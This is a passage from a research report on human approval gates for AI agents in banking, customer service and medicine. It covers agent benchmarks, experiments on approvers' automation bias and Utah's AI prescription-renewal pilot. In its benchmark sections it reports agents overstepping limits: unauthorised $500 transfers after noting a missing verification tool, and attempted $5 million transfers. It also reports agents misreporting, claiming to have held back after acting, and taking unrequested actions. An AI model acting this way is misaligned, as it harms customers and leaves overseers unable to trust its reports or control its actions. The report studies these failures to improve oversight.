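*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives a figure of about 2,995 error-free cases for an error rate of 0.1%. By the same formula, removing the human check on the $50,000 transfer would take about 6,000 error-free transfers, because that check breaks even at an error rate of 0.05%. The check on the renewal breaks even at 1.1%, so removing it would take about 270 error-free cases. Similar cases provide less evidence, since 100 invoices from one supplier may all share the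 same source of error. The count also restarts when the model or its instructions change.

Deployers can measure d, the share of errors that approvers catch, by planting known errors among the requests they review, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. For past cases without a known answer, it suggests having people decide again with enough time and comparing the results with what approvers catch under a normal workload. Where d is unknown, Chatrath and colleagues report the lowest reviewer success rate at which a system would still meet its target. Deployers can then test their staff against that figure.

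H is the hardest to observe in ordinary operation. Few customers and patients whose requests were delayed or failed will report the consequences, so the deployer has to follow up with them. A deployer also cannot improve one value without changing the others. When Hossain and colleagues showed approvers fuller evidence, the approvers caught more wrong actions but took about twice as long and refused more legitimate ones.

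A different problem is that harm to health is hard to price. In the renewal case at 1%, raising L from $2,000 to $2,300 is enough to make the gate pass, and nobody can value a drug injury that exactly. An average H of $10 is just as imprecise, and it could mean that every patient suffers a small nuisance or that one in 100 suffers $1,000 of harm and the rest suffer none. Using a separate gate for each drug would help, because late insulin can do far more harm than a late antihistamine.

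One way to avoid putting a price on harm is to limit it directly. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) lets an agent act on stored information only if the expected loss and the chance of a serious loss are both below fixed limits, and acting costs no more than holding back. Chatrath and colleagues set a required success rate and look for the cheapest form of oversight that meets it. Someone still has to choose the limit, and allowing one serious error in 10,000 renewals trades injuries against delays just as a dollar figure does. But a doctor or a regulator can discuss that limit without first agreeing on what an injury is worth.

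## Benchmark tests: do agents stop when they should?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known right outcomes, which an agent carries out in a simulated shop, bank or clinic. It gives an inexpensive first estimate of how often an agent acts wrongly, for use in the cost rule. Many safety benchmarks count only wrong actions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 risky scenarios and found that 47.1% of runs were unsafe on average. Warning the agents not to exceed their authority lowered the rate for most kinds of risk. But an agent that refused every request would score as perfectly safe on this measure, so the paper also checked, on a smaller set of runs, whether safer agents still completed their tasks.

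### Tests that score both errors

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks to measure how often agents act when they should stop and stop when they should act. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs only by one change to the request, the tools or the data, which gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask a question. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses between them at random scores at most 25%.

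The table lists the eight reasons to stop. The refund examples are illustrations, but the benchmark's own tasks range from travel bookings to bank transfers.

| Reason to stop | Example at a refund desk | When the agent can notice | Pairs handled correctly, average of 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | The customer doesn't say which order | Before starting | 51% |
| Ambiguous request | "Sort out my subscription" could mean pause or cancel | Before starting | 39% |
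| Conflicting constraints | The customer wants the money on a card they have closed | Before starting | 33% |
| High stakes | The request would also erase the customer's account | Before starting | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | The agent has no tool for refunds in foreign currency | Before starting | 67% |
| Tool failure | The order database returns an error | During the work | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The shop's record shows a delivery, the courier's a loss | During the work | 28% |
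| Emerging risk | Someone changed the payout account an hour ago | During the work | 55% |

Models did best when they lacked a tool the task required and worst when two records contradicted each other. The weakness with contradictory records is a problem for dispute handling, because such contradictions often cause the dispute.

On average, the models failed 19.4% of the tasks they should have carried out and 40.9% of those they should have stopped. Both figures include failures other than wrongly stopping or wrongly acting. On the tasks they should have carried out, some agents tried but never reached the required action. On the tasks they should have stopped, the agent took no forbidden action in 17.8% of runs but didn't tell the user it had stopped, which would leave a customer waiting without an explanation. In another 19.7% of runs the agent went ahead, and in 2.6% it acted and then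 claimed to have held back.

Some of the mistakes were serious. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and then made unauthorised $500 transfers. Three models tried to send $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

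In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop came up during the work, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's output, so more information would not have helped. The models also took no more care with tasks that would change records, stopping correctly on 58.5% of them, compared with 61.8% of tasks that asked only for a report. Both results support putting gates in the harness.

The two best models each got just under 60% of pairs right, but they made different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 9.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and 34.6% of those it should have stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 23.5% and 21.0%, respectively. An agent should stop half of the benchmark's tasks, but which model is better in practice depends on the share of real tasks that it should stop.

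If 50 of 1,000 cases at a service desk called for stopping and the benchmark's failure rates carried over, Gemini would wrongly act on about 17 of those 50 and wrongly hold about 90 of the other 950. Opus would wrongly act on about 11 and wrongly hold about 223. Choosing Opus would avoid about 7 wrong actions but cause about 133 more wrong holds, so it makes sense only if a wrong action is at least about 20 times as bad as a wrong hold. That is likely for a $50,000 transfer but unlikely for a $40 refund. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) counts a missed handoff to a person as five times as bad as a needless one, then repeats the calculation at ratios from 1:1 to 20:1. None of these ratios comes from measured harm to patients, so a clinic would have to supply its own.

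The models in AgentAbstain date from spring 2026 or earlier, and each attempted each task once, so the exact rates may already be out of date. The finding that completing tasks and stopping when they should are largely separate abilities is more likely to last. Newer Claude and Gemini models stopped correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at finishing tasks but worse at stopping. When deployers repeat tests after changing models, they should therefore test both abilities.

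### Deciding when to escalate

In AgentAbstain, an agent can stop correctly by either refusing or asking a question. But in a bank or hospital, the right response is often to pass the case to someone with more authority. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tests this with 600 situations drawn from public reports on aviation, law enforcement and emergency management. In each situation, a supervisor or colleague makes a request, and the model must cooperate, refuse or escalate to a higher authority or formal review. Each of these three responses is correct in about a third of cases. Every request has a neutral version and three versions that apply pressure through urgency, authority or conformity, which makes 2,400 cases in total.

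Working alone, the eight models chose correctly 59% of the time. They escalated only 3.8% of the cases that called for cooperation or refusal, but a low rate of needless escalation does not show good judgment. Two of the smallest models never escalated needlessly, yet chose correctly only 41% and 44% of the time. Models also often cooperated when they should not have. When a model decided to cooperate, it was wrong 36% of the time on average.

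Sheshanarayana and Magar then split the work among four agents. One looked for policy violations, one for hidden harm and one for a need for oversight, and the fourth made the decision. Needless escalation rose to 28.3% and overall accuracy fell to 55%, but the share of decisions to cooperate that were wrong fell from 36% to 16%. Fewer wrong approvals could justify the extra escalation for large transfers, but on a refund desk it would fill the staff's queue. Much of the rise in needless escalation seems to come from the agent that looks only for reasons to escalate. Removing the oversight agent from the team running on the model Phi-4 reduced needless escalation from 41.9% to 22.7%.

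DiscernBench is weak evidence about current agents in banks or clinics. It uses Gemini 2.5 and six small open-weight models, contains no banking or clinical cases, and doesn't let the model ask a question before deciding.

It can also be hard to tell which escalations are needless. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an agent that assesses the readings of patients monitored at home. Two physicians reviewed the 17 cases in which it differed most from the majority of human raters and upheld its escalation in 88% to 94% of them. Scoring the agent against the majority would have counted those escalations as errors. Seventeen extreme cases can't show that its ordinary escalations were justified, but a clinic should have someone review a sample of the escalations that seem needless before trying to reduce them.

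### Customer service: the τ-bench line

The best-known tests of customer service agents come from Sierra, a company that builds such agents. In its τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, following a script with a goal, such as returning a delivered order. The agent receives a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the 2024 original had 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and that the agent also had to give the customer the required information.

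Checking the database catches both refunds given to ineligible customers and refunds wrongly refused, because either error leaves the records different from what they should be. But the usual score combines all failures, so if an agent passes 80% of tasks, a deployer would need to read the failed conversations to find out whether the other 20% were wrong refunds, wrong refusals or other mistakes.

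The original τ-bench is now mainly of historical interest. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, with problems such as incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), the simulated customer also has tools, so the agent may have to ask the customer to do something. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models now pass more than 80% of tasks in the airline, retail and telecom versions.

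The banking version is much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 tasks for a fictional bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a charge and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects increases while a dispute is pending, so agents that handle the requests in the order given often fail.

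When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 later passed 37.4% in Sierra's tests. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with Sierra's.

Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models every document they needed, the best score at launch was only 39.7%. Some agents acted on customers' claims that contradicted the bank's records. In one task, the system shows that a dispute is still under review, the customer claims that the bank has approved it, and many agents credit the account without checking. Sierra also found that models took steps nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute while replacing a card. Requiring staff to approve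 credits and disputes would give them a chance to catch both mistakes.

The newest test in the series, Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench*, has an agent build the customer service agent. This developer agent receives a simulated business's records and can send questions to a simulated client. The best system, using Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the hidden test tasks. With an engineer who knew the business well, the same class of model reached 82.2%. One reason for the difference was that the developer agents asked the client at most four questions on tasks with 20 to 25 requirements that only the client knew. A business that lets an agent build its customer service agent should check the requirements itself before testing the result.

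### Succeeding every time

A single score doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. Pass^k measures this as the chance that all k separate attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, so it is always at least as high.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

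pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 90% success rate gets through eight attempts without a failure only 0.9^8 = 43% of the time.

A firm handling thousands of cases needs this kind of figure because each customer gets one attempt. At 90% success, 10,000 refund requests produce about 1,000 failures. Even at 99.9%, the chance of handling 1,000 requests without a failure is only 37%. So the firm has to plan for mistakes at any realistic success rate.

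An agent's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of Sierra's banking tasks at the first attempt. If every task were equally hard, it would succeed four times in a row only 2% of the time. Its actual rate of four successes in a row (pass^4) was 20.6%, so it must handle some tasks reliably and fail others almost every time. A deployer can find out which by running each type of case several times, since a single run can't show whether a success was reliable or lucky. The deployer can then let the agent handle the types it always gets right and require a human check for the rest.

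### Agents in medical records and facing bank fraud

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) checks what agents do in medical records as well as what they write. Its 100 tasks are adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The agent works in a test copy of a record system where its orders take effect, and a program checks whether the right prescription, test or referral now exists. A language model grades most of the reasoning and the written notes.

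GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks in a single attempt and 28% in all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with 31.7% and 18%. Both models rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often they left out something required, such as a dose or a plan for monitoring the patient.

The agents' most common failure in carrying out actions was to write the correct order in the patient's note without placing it. This has the same effect as wrongly holding the order back, although nobody decided to hold it. The next doctor might read that the patient is getting a scan when nobody has ordered one. An approval gate can't catch this because no order reaches the approver, but software that compares the note with the orders could.

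*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) points out that only three of the 300 tasks in MedAgentBench, an older test, require a medication order. The test also tells agents that their orders have succeeded but doesn't save them. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues ran 50 of the tasks five times each with identical inputs. At the setting that allowed more randomness, Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 tasks it placed an order on some runs but not others, and in 28 it changed a recorded value, a dose or the substance to test for. The benchmark gave 22 of the 43 tasks a failing mark on every run, which hid the differences between runs.

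Llama 3.1 8B is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't expect their rates to hold for other models. But their method is worth copying. A clinic can run the same renewal request five times and compare the drug and dose in each order.

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) takes the banking environment from τ-Knowledge and replaces the honest customer with a fraudulent one. The agent can reset PINs, change contact details and move money. A judge reads the whole conversation, because an earlier remark can make an ordinary request unsafe. For example, a customer may normally move money between their own accounts, but not after admitting that the money is somebody else's payroll.

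Four agents handled between 49% and 65% of the 107 attacks safely. Their most common weaknesses were attacks by money mules, who move criminal money through an account, and by account holders who make false claims. An agent also fails a task if it leaks protected data or gives a false reason when it escalates, even if no money is lost. The scores come from a single run of each task and cover only fraudulent callers. They don't measure how many honest customers the same agents would turn away, which a bank would need to know before using the scores to set its gates.

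### What simulated cases leave out

Simulated customers mostly follow their scripts. Shi and colleagues had people check 194 of the banking conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could have spoiled the task. But they acknowledge that their simulated customers don't reproduce real people's range of expertise, local language and garbled grammar. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and measured how their behaviour differed from that of simulated customers.

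Benchmarks can count an agent's mistakes but can't measure the harm they would cause, because nobody is harmed in a simulation. Wrongly refusing a $20 refund and wrongly freezing a rent payment each count as one failed task, and a simulated patient doesn't run out of medicine. Evidence of the harm from delays and mistaken refusals therefore has to come from real cases. FraudBench also uses a fixed set of attacks, whereas a fraudster who can make money from an agent will keep trying new ones.

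Benchmarks are also too small to measure rare errors. Suppose an agent passed all 97 banking tasks, and the tasks were a fair sample of a bank's real cases. The formula given earlier for error-free cases would put the agent's error rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence, but removing the human check from the $50,000 transfer would require a rate below 0.05%.

None of these tests resembles a run lasting weeks. Most runs in ForesightSafety-SAGE end after four turns, MedAgentBench allows eight rounds and PhysicianBench allows 100 rounds of tool calls. PhysicianBench also gives the agent a fresh copy of the record for each task, so an error on one patient can't affect the next. Salle and colleagues found that summaries drop a user's prohibitions in long runs. A deployer can test for this by adapting AgentAbstain's pairs to its own past cases. The deployer would give the agent an instruction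 such as "check with me before cancelling", add enough other work to force several summaries, and then send a request that should make the agent stop. Running the same sequence without the instruction would show whether the agent also stops when it has no reason to.

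## Experiments on the people who approve, and on who gets blamed

In the cost rule, d is the share of wrong actions that an approver catches. The worked examples set d at 80%, but experiments suggest it can be much lower, depending on how convincing the wrong suggestion looks and how hard it is to check. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily and disregard information that contradicts them.

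*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

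### Clinicians who get faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested the same weakness with a language model. In the trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using such models and evaluating their output. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time in the group given the planted errors and 90.5% in the other group.

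Because only half of the cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice the average. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. But the comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so the 14-point drop combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial can't show how well these physicians would have done without ChatGPT.

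*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), a smaller Spanish study, does include an unaided comparison, with 13 family doctors conducting 260 simulated consultations either with or without an AI assistant. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Counting every match as deference would therefore greatly overstate the bias, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped doctors include the correct diagnosis in their top three, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it.

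*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied what makes a wrong answer persuasive. In the experiment, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

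In 48 of the decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the model then offered a wrong one. Physicians who thought none of the cited sources supported the model kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own answer in only 8 of 23, or 35%. These numbers are small, and the study did not randomize which citations were convincing, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, a 35% catch rate is too low to justify some of the gates discussed earlier. If 2% of prescription renewals were wrong and an approver caught 35% of those, each review would prevent an average of $14 of harm but cost $17.80.

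Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) measured wrong approvals and wrong refusals in a task that closely resembles an approval gate, in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Thirty US pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each one. They did this 100 times alone and 100 times with advice from image-recognition software, which isn't a language model. Half also saw how confident the software was.

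| Bottle and advice | Correct decisions without AI | With advice | With advice and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, software rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, software accepts it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, software accepts it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, software rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Working alone, the pharmacists caught about as many errors as the worked examples assume. False alarms from the software reduced their accuracy more than false reassurance did. With plain advice, they refused 18.8% of the correct bottles that the software had rejected, compared with 5.4% of correct bottles when working alone. In a real pharmacy, those refusals would have made patients wait for medicine that was ready. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the software's confidence protected against wrong approvals. But each pharmacist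 saw only two wrong bottles that the software had accepted, so the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions out of 30.

Human checks worked much better in some studies. In a randomised trial of an image model for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists adopted an AI error to the patient's detriment in 0.2% of readings. That figure includes readings in which the AI was right, so it doesn't show how often the pathologists rejected a wrong answer. In *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

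A clinician who has just spoken to the patient can compare the draft with what was said, but an employee who sees a refund case only through the agent's summary has nothing to check it against. Even in medical notes, omissions are particularly hard to spot, according to the review.

### Bank and customer service staff

In the largest experiment with financial staff, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received advice from a system built to be fair, others from one that discriminated. The professionals rejected almost half of the recommendations, but they followed both systems equally often, in 55% of cases.

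Loan evaluators did better in a field experiment that Tian Lu describes in an Arizona State University interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Some of the evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. They disagreed with it about as often as before, but chose better cases to disagree on, especially where the factors seemed inconsistent. Wrongful rejections of good borrowers fell without a significant rise in risky approvals, but disagreeing too often made decisions worse. This is one of the few results showing that a reviewer can reduce wrong holds, although the algorithm was an ordinary credit model and the interview gives no effect sizes.

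*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) tested investment advice at a large European savings bank and found that giving a banker the final say did not reduce the quality of the advice. Customers were also more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved. That extra trust is misplaced if the banker hasn't checked the advice. Customers who approve an agent's actions themselves are also easy to steer. In an online experiment, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, 2026) found that a chatbot promoting the worse of two funds cut the share of good choices by almost 30 percentage points.

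Evidence on customer service is thinner. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, staff who used generative AI replied faster and sent a larger share of the messages in a chat. No published experiment appears to have planted wrong refunds among an agent's proposals and counted how many the staff caught. A business that needs d for a refund desk therefore has to measure it at that desk.

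### When requests pile up

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving without reading as requests pile up. It builds up over many decisions, whereas automation bias can affect a single one. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports Anthropic's finding that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic also described users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. The relevant measure is how often users approve harmful requests.

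Hospitals had the same problem long before language models. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors can override the warnings. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing, Nanji and colleagues judged about half of the overrides appropriate, often because the doctor already knew the information in the alert. When most warnings can be safely ignored, people learn to ignore later ones too.

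A single visible mistake does little to stop people from allowing automatic data sharing. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, had people grant or refuse a simulated assistant access to their data. About 95% allowed automatic sharing at least once, according to Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*. When the assistant asked for data irrelevant to the task, the proportion choosing to always share fell only from about 83% to 74%.

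Rare errors are also easier to miss. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search luggage. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trials of faulty advice usually put errors in a large share of cases. Lester and colleagues, for example, lowered their software's accuracy from 98.5% to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough mistakes. An approver whose agent is wrong once in 500 transfers may therefore miss a larger share of errors than people did in those trials, and that share may grow as agents improve.

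### What helps reviewers catch more

Showing evidence beside a request helps only if it lets the approver detect a mistake. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists either no AI advice or GPT-4's diagnoses in one of three formats. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possibilities followed the top one 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning.

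Step-by-step reasoning also raised overall accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI. But GPT-4 was right more often in that format, and the advantage was no longer significant in cases where its correctness was the same across formats. The original record is probably more useful on an approval screen than an agent's account of its reasons, because the account may repeat the agent's mistake. Hossain and colleagues also found that fuller evidence slows review.

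A warning from outside the agent is more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgment of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't separate the effects of the two cues. Other models may also recognise planted errors more easily than a model's natural mistakes, which they may share.

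*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University, also found that clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. An approval screen can therefore ask for the reviewer's decision before showing the agent's proposal. Asking the reviewer questions has a smaller and less predictable effect. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who answered prompts about the assumptions in an AI's writing plan missed the fewest errors, while those who answered "what if" prompts missed the most.

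Simpler information can also help. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) describes an experiment in which loan underwriters made better decisions with AI signals designed to account for people's mistakes with probabilities, even though those signals contained less information.

The evidence for sending approvers fewer requests comes more from the history of drug alerts than from these trials. Each participant in the trials got a set number of cases, so the trials can't show how much a shorter queue would help. Still, the cost rule already favours dropping the check on a $40 refund, which leaves approvers more time to check the $50,000 transfer. Planting test errors measures d and also makes errors more common, which should keep approvers more alert if the result of Wolfe and colleagues also applies to them. Airports do this by projecting images of fake weapons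 onto X-rays of real bags. A deployer that copies the method needs to block any planted payment that an approver misses.

A second review is expensive for what it adds. If two people each independently miss 20% of wrong transfers, together they miss 4%. For the $50,000 transfer, the second review prevents another $16 of expected loss and costs $15, so a delay costing more than $1 would outweigh the benefit. For a $500,000 transfer with the same error rate, it would prevent $160 of expected loss. Two people who read the same misleading summary won't miss errors independently, so the second should work from the original records.

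None of these measures helps if the reviewer can't solve the case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment that gave people the 122 test questions on which an AI was least confident. The AI had got 76 of them wrong. People working alone answered only 19.3% of those 76 correctly, and AI assistance did not significantly improve their accuracy. Escalating a doubtful case helps only if it reaches someone with the knowledge, records or time that the agent lacked.

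### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to a person in such a position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in a 2019 paper that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of the paper's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and handed control to confused pilots. Much of the public discussion then focused on the pilots' errors.

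Mock-juror studies test part of this idea. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 US adults considered two lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain; in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers varied whether the jurors heard about an AI and whether it had found the problem.

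When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors held the radiologist liable, according to AZmed, a radiology software company. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports 56.3% when no AI was used. Penn State reports that jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who agreed with the AI than one who disagreed with it. Jurors were also more lenient when told how often the AI was wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

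In a follow-up study, the same research team varied how the radiologist used the AI. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, in which a patient with a suspected stroke received a clot-dissolving drug that worsened a bleed the radiologist had missed. The 282 mock jurors each heard one of two versions, with the same mistake and injury in both. When the AI flagged the scan first and the radiologist then looked once and overruled it, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient. The share was 52.9% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

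These results support Elish's idea only in part. The radiologists had full control over their reading, and the AI was right, so jurors were punishing them for rejecting good advice. Jurors also decided whether the radiologist was liable without dividing the blame among the radiologist, the hospital and the developer, so the studies can't show that blame moved from the company to the person. In a closer test, jurors would consider an agent's wrong action and an approver who had seconds to check it, then choose whom to hold responsible.

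The studies show a bad incentive. If overruling an AI that turns out to be right increases the risk of losing a lawsuit, while agreeing with it offers some protection, a cautious approver has a legal reason to agree, on top of automation bias. The same incentive can also cause wrong holds, because a pharmacist who fears being blamed for ignoring an alarm will refuse more prescriptions that were fine.

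The risk is greatest for someone who approves in name only. An approver who must clear 500 requests in an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each, and may see only the agent's summary. Insurance doctors who sign off denials in bulk can be in this position, as can a physician whose name appears on prescription renewals that an AI handles. Their signatures may prevent few errors, yet they give a patient, a regulator or a court an obvious person to blame. The deployer usually sets the queue length and decides what the approver can see. If it can't show that its approvers catch errors planted as a test at the pace it demands, it should answer for the mistakes they miss.

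## Deployment in medicine: Utah's AI prescription pilots

In January 2026, an AI agent began handling prescription renewals for patients in Utah, a job that state law reserves for licensed professionals. Its developer, Doctronic, also runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service, and works under an agreement with two state bodies. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive particular state rules to test an AI product. The Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to treat the agent's renewals as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic follows the agreement's terms.

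### What the agent checks

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. Despite the word "draft" in its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent checks that the name matches the patient's and reads the drug and dose. It then searches Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.

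Next, the agent interviews the patient. It confirms the drug and dose, how the patient takes the drug, what condition it treats and whether it still works. It asks about side effects, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that were due, and it checks for interactions with the patient's other medicines and supplements. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the agent supports a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It escalates anything complicated or contradictory, and the patient can ask for a physician at any point. Each renewal costs the patient $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a commentary by the law firm Dinsmore.

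Under the original procedure, a patient whose identity or label the agent couldn't verify got only an email address for technical support. Someone with a genuine prescription but a blurred label could have their request wrongly held, with no clinician to review it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* now lists an identity mismatch as a reason to hand a case to a person.

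The agent may renew only drugs on a fixed list. The signed version had 192, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine containing butalbital, leaving 190. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The agent also can't start a new drug or change a dose, and a patient must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. Like an action ceiling, these limits apply however confident the agent is.

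### From full review to sampling

The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, so the agent only recommends. For the next 1,000 patients, the agent itself sends renewals to the pharmacy, and physicians review all of them afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

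The state later changed the rule for leaving the first phase, and each group of drugs now advances separately, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. This is a large improvement. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, and if those are the groups, an even split of the original 250 prescriptions would have given each class about 28. By the formula given earlier, if 28 renewals contain no errors, the error rate is probably below about 10%. With 250, it is probably below about 1.2%. Under the original rule, blood thinners, a class of five drugs, might have left full review after hardly any cases.

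After reaching 250, a group advances only if the office approves. The agreement lists the measures to report, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no pass mark for them.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a review of a 10% sample in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of every case. If 1% of 1,000 renewals were wrong, a physician would see all ten errors under full review and, on average, one in a 10% sample.

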